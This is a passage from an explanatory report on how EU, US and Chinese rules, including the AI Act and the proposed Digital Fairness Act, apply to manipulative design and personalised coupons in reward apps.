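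Article 25 forbids platforms from deceiving or manipulating users through interface design. But it doesn't apply to practices that the EU's general consumer law or data protection law already covers, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out. This exception is large because consumer law covers much of what a shopping app does to sell things.

Platforms must also name whoever paid for an advert and state the main parameters of their recommender systems, meaning the criteria that matter most and why. They do not have to publish how much weight each criterion gets. A voucher platform could therefore truthfully state that its offers depend on crowding, distance and the user's past visits without revealing whose interests the offers usually favour.

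Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling. This rule covers recommendations and doesn't require platforms to give people who switch profiling off the same discounts as everyone else. The platforms must also assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to users' mental and physical wellbeing, every year and before launching any feature likely to affect those risks critically. Vetted researchers can request data to study the same risks.

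Most reward apps are too small for these duties or are not platforms. The main law for them is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which bans misleading and aggressive selling by any trader who targets EU consumers. The directive is broad, but enforcement is slow because authorities often have to show in each case that a practice is unfair.

### The AI Act's high threshold

The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban on manipulative techniques applies only if all of these conditions hold:

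- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- It aims to distort people's behaviour, or in fact distorts it, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- Someone therefore makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A companion ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm.

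Mira's coffee coupon would not meet the last condition, however manipulative the agency's timing. A betting app that sends free bets to a gambler in debt whenever he is most likely to give in might meet all four. There are harder cases in between, such as a shopping app whose coupons lead someone to overspend by £15 a week. The Act's preamble states that harm can build up over time, but also that ordinary lawful advertising is not manipulative in itself.

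The third condition is close to the definition of uplift, which many operators' software estimates for every user. A regulator with access to those estimates would have unusually good evidence that an offer changed behaviour. The regulator would still need to prove manipulation, since every successful advert changes behaviour to some extent.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the 2005 directive. According to the explanatory memorandum in the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the directive predates the "data and attention economy" and personalisation. The proposal is not law, and the European Parliament and national governments can still change it. As drafted, it would not apply until 12 months after entering into force.

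Article 10 would forbid traders from operating online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise to materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording resembles the DSA's, but the ban would cover every trader with an online interface, including a supermarket with its own app. An annex lists practices that would be illegal in all circumstances. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that there are ten, including false claims of low stock and nagging pop-ups.

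*From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that the proposed Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act, a slightly earlier proposal to protect children online, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act would require services to let users switch off features that encourage compulsive use, if the trader designed them to have that effect or could reasonably foresee it.

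The table shows how the proposal would apply to common features of reward apps. Some entries are inferences, because much will depend on how regulators and courts interpret the final text.

| Feature | Relevant articles | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| "Only two coffees left" when there are 200 | 10 | Banned |
| Streaks | 17 | Allowed with an off switch |
| Points for watching or scrolling | 17 | Off switch needed if compulsive use is foreseeable |
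| Points that users buy | 14 | Allowed, but prices must also appear in real money |
| Free prize wheel | 10 and 17 | Allowed unless manipulative, perhaps with an off switch |
| Coupon based on an adult's shopping history | 12 and 13 | Usually allowed |
| Promotional coupon based on health data | 12 | Banned if it counts as a profiled advert |

The rules on virtual currencies and loot boxes (virtual packages with surprise contents) concern things people pay for, so points and prizes that users earn seem to fall outside them. That leaves a notable gap for reward apps, whose users typically earn rewards with their time, purchases or data. The draft would help to fill this gap by making clear that continuing to use a service counts as a commercial decision, a change that Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*.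 Regulators could therefore apply consumer law to an app that manipulates people into watching for another hour, even if they buy nothing.

### Personalised coupons and what the trader knows

The proposal is much less strict about personalised coupons. Article 12 would ban adverts based on profiling if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the person is a minor, or if the profiling uses sensitive data such as health information. Article 13 would ban personalised prices that are likely to cause harm, but only if the trader knows with the same certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. A coupon changes what a customer pays, so Article 13 probably covers at least some coupons. Neither article would require traders to collect more data to find out who is vulnerable.

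That exemption makes sense for privacy, but the rule would miss software that sends more offers to compulsive shoppers without anyone having identified them. The trader wouldn't know with reasonable certainty that any particular customer is vulnerable, and investigating less would lower its legal risk. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the Commission's impact assessment had favoured a broader ban on personalised adverts that exploit vulnerabilities, which is missing from Article 12. Requiring traders to test whether offers go disproportionately to people who later return goods or fall behind on payments would be more useful than a rule based on what traders know.

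Critics also disagree about who would count as vulnerable. The draft expands the list of age, disability and credulity to include "any specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. Sibony and colleagues see this as recognition that anybody can become vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, is more critical and stresses that tiredness, loneliness or money worries can change how people respond to commercial pressure. Under the draft's wording, a recent bereavement might well qualify, but Mira being flustered at 7.40 almost certainly would not. The general ban in Article 10 might still protect her if the operator chose that moment because she was flustered, but a court would first have to accept that timing is part of how an interface operates.

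### Whether an off switch is enough

Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues that the proposal leaves too much work to users. She fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusal tiresome and the public blamed the law. The Commission considered turning attention-maximising features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Among people who answered the Commission's consultation and supported EU action on addictive design, 58 per cent wanted such features to be opt-in. These respondents were not representative of the public, but even among them, support for opt-in was far from unanimous.

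The experiments on phone limits suggest that off switches can work, though probably less well when nobody helps users set them. Features that start switched on will mostly stay on. If they started switched off, a user who enjoys streaks could turn them on with one tap. The Commission's guidance already recommends that platforms disable communication streaks and push notifications by default for children, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*.

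It is harder to say whether a manipulative feature becomes lawful once users can switch it off. Domínguez de Olazábal wants legislators to make clear that it does not. The draft's ban on conduct that undermines its digital rules would help when the switch is hard to find, but it doesn't obviously settle this point.

Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, would go much further and end tracking and profiling for advertising altogether. He points out that advertisers could still use context, for example by promoting sports gear in a fitness app. A station café could likewise offer the same voucher to everyone on the platform at 8 o'clock. Such a ban would remove the personal data behind most covert targeting, but if it also covered public rewards, it could make it impossible to target them well.

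Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) trace manipulative design to business models that depend on engagement in *Digital Fairness Act*, which was written before the proposal appeared. Rules about screen design do not remove the incentive those models create, so an operator could comply with every rule on buttons and countdowns while its software still maximised redemptions.

### Industry's objections

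EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission's consultation that existing law already covers these harms. They are partly right, since the Temu case relied on the old directive. But that case took two years to produce commitments, even on practices as crude as forced games. A list of banned tricks should make similar cases quicker, because authorities would not have to prove each time that a trick is unfair.

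The German online retailers' association bevh, in APA-OTS's *Digital Fairness Act stellt Handel vor rechtlichen Systemwechsel* (2026), objects that traders would have to prove they did not know a target group included vulnerable customers. It expects cautious firms to give up targeted offers even where customers would benefit. If the burden of proof does work this way, small shops could struggle to meet it, but traders would also have less reason to avoid finding out whether their target groups include vulnerable people. Where the burden falls can decide a case, as when German shops defeated consumer groups' claims over app-only discounts partly because the groups lacked evidence.

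The association also complains that the draft would outlaw permanently displayed discount offers online, although they are normal in physical shops. A permanent discount from a price that nobody pays is misleading both online and in shops, though a sign in a shop window is not manipulative just because it stays there.

Other trade bodies put more weight on enforcement. Bitkom (2026) criticises the extra bureaucracy and wants authorities to apply existing law more consistently. Handelsverband, Austria's retail association, supports the proposal's aim in *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) because false scarcity and manipulative buying incentives also hurt honest competitors. It also calls for action against sellers based outside the EU.

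The proposal addresses that demand. It would apply to any trader targeting EU consumers. Because it would be a regulation, the Commission itself could investigate certain cross-border infringements and impose fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover, or up to €30 million for a firm with a turnover of €500 million. In its impact assessment, which Domínguez de Olazábal cites, the Commission estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm a year, or roughly €30 for each person in the EU. This figure includes the value of lost time, which is hard to estimate.

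### Disclosure in New York and controls in China

American regulators have approached personalised coupons as a question of "surveillance pricing", the use of personal data to set individual prices. In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published early findings from a study of firms that supply pricing tools. The study created no new duties for firms, but it found that the tools could use a person's location, browsing and even mouse movements. In one hypothetical example, a shop identifies a customer as a new parent and puts expensive baby thermometers at the top of the search results. The parent may pay more even though the price of each thermometer stays the same, so a law about prices alone would not cover this kind of steering.

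New York State went further with its Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, which requires businesses that use personal data to set a price by algorithm to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". They face a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. The National Retail Federation argued in court that the law violated free speech and would mislead shoppers, because its members use such algorithms mainly to offer discounts. A federal judge dismissed the case in October 2025, and the law took effect the following month while the federation appealed.

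People who see the New York notice learn that their data affected the price, but not which data or what others pay. A customer with a 10 per cent coupon and another with a 20 per cent coupon could see the same sentence. The experiments on disclosed nudges give little reason to expect the notice to change what people buy. It may mainly help journalists and regulators find out which firms personalise prices.

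China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, are broader. Operators must tell users the basic principles of their algorithms, offer an option that doesn't use personal characteristics, and let users delete the labels attached to them. They may not use algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, or impose unreasonable price differences based on users' habits and preferences. In a campaign that began in November 2024, the authorities also told platforms to explain who can get coupons and how many there are, and not to use messages such as "you came too late" to hide the real reason for refusing one. No European or American rule deals so directly with how coupons work.

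However, the specified fines are small, at no more than 100,000 yuan (about €12,000) for many breaches. The same rules require algorithms to promote "mainstream values", so the state that enforces them also has its own aims for steering people. A rule against excessive spending protects shoppers whoever enforces it, but users in China have little power to challenge how the state uses its influence over recommendations.

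### A duty of loyalty

Rules against particular tricks risk becoming outdated as designers invent new ones. The American legal scholar Jack Balkin argues for a more general duty, under which companies that collect sensitive data from people who depend on them would be "information fiduciaries". Like doctors and lawyers, these companies know far more about their clients than their clients know about them, so he argues they should owe duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. They could still make money, as doctors do, but not by using what they know against the people they serve.

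For a reward app, this would rule out sending a voucher when a user's mood is lowest. It would also cover new techniques that are not on any list, and it resembles the duty of care that Sax suggests for health apps.

The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that directors already owe duties to shareholders, and that a company cannot be loyal to both shareholders and users if it earns its income by keeping people scrolling. Balkin replied that directors' duties to shareholders never require them to break the law, so a statutory duty to users would take priority. He seems right about the law, since a shareholder can't demand profits from illegal conduct. In practice, though, the company would still earn more by reading its duty of loyalty as narrowly as possible, and users would rarely have the evidence to challenge it. Doctors also owe loyalty to their patients, yet many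 countries still restrict payments from drug firms to the doctors who prescribe their products. A duty of loyalty for apps would likewise work better if funders could not pay them for each redemption.

A duty of loyalty to users also fits public schemes awkwardly. The rail agency wants Mira to wait forty minutes to help other passengers, which a wholly loyal adviser would not suggest unless the coffee made up for the wait. The duty would have to let the agency openly ask her to help others, but forbid it to hide the disadvantages to her. In the United States, the idea remains mostly a proposal. Senator Brian Schatz has repeatedly introduced a bill to impose such duties on online services, but Congress has not passed it.

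### When the operator is a public body

Consumer law binds traders, meaning people or organisations acting in the course of business, and a public body can be a trader. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice held that a German public health insurance fund had to obey the 2005 directive when it gave its members misleading information about leaving the fund. By that reasoning, a rail agency that sells tickets would probably count as a trader when it promotes its trains. A health department that offers a free walking app and sells nothing could argue much more convincingly that consumer law, including the proposed ban on manipulative interfaces, does not apply to it. Its corporate sponsors would still have to obey consumer law when they used the app to advertise.

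The AI Act applies to public authorities. It prohibits scoring people on their social behaviour if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. A city could give points for off-peak travel, but it could not use those points to decide who gets a council flat.

EU data protection law also binds public bodies, though less strictly in some ways. An agency can often rely on its public task instead of asking for consent. Users can object, but the agency may continue if it shows compelling grounds, and each EU country decides whether public bodies can face fines. Elsewhere, the privacy laws that bind companies may not cover public agencies at all. California's consumer privacy law covers for-profit businesses, not agencies such as BART, and Singapore's main data protection law exempts public agencies, which follow separate government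 rules.

Health apps may also have to meet EU rules on medical devices. Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching the last mile?*, examined a chatbot that nudges stroke patients to follow medical advice and found that small design choices can decide whether those rules apply. Software that offers general health information is usually not covered, but tailoring advice to a patient's condition can bring it under the rules. Software that informs treatment decisions normally needs clinical evidence and an outside review. A walking app that rewards everybody for 8,000 steps would probably escape these requirements, even if its streaks were manipulative, because the rules exist to ensure that medical products are safe and effective.

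Public bodies have duties that shops do not. They generally need legal authority for what they do, must treat people equally, and have to answer freedom of information requests and challenges in court. These duties help in disputes about who gets a reward or how much the scheme costs, but they are less useful against a message sent when someone is flustered. Few people would go to court over something as small as a coffee, and most would never learn why the message came when it did. A council could provide much of the missing protection by making the consumer-law ban on manipulation a condition of its contract with the app's developer, and by letting an ombudsman investigate complaints and inspect the targeting software.
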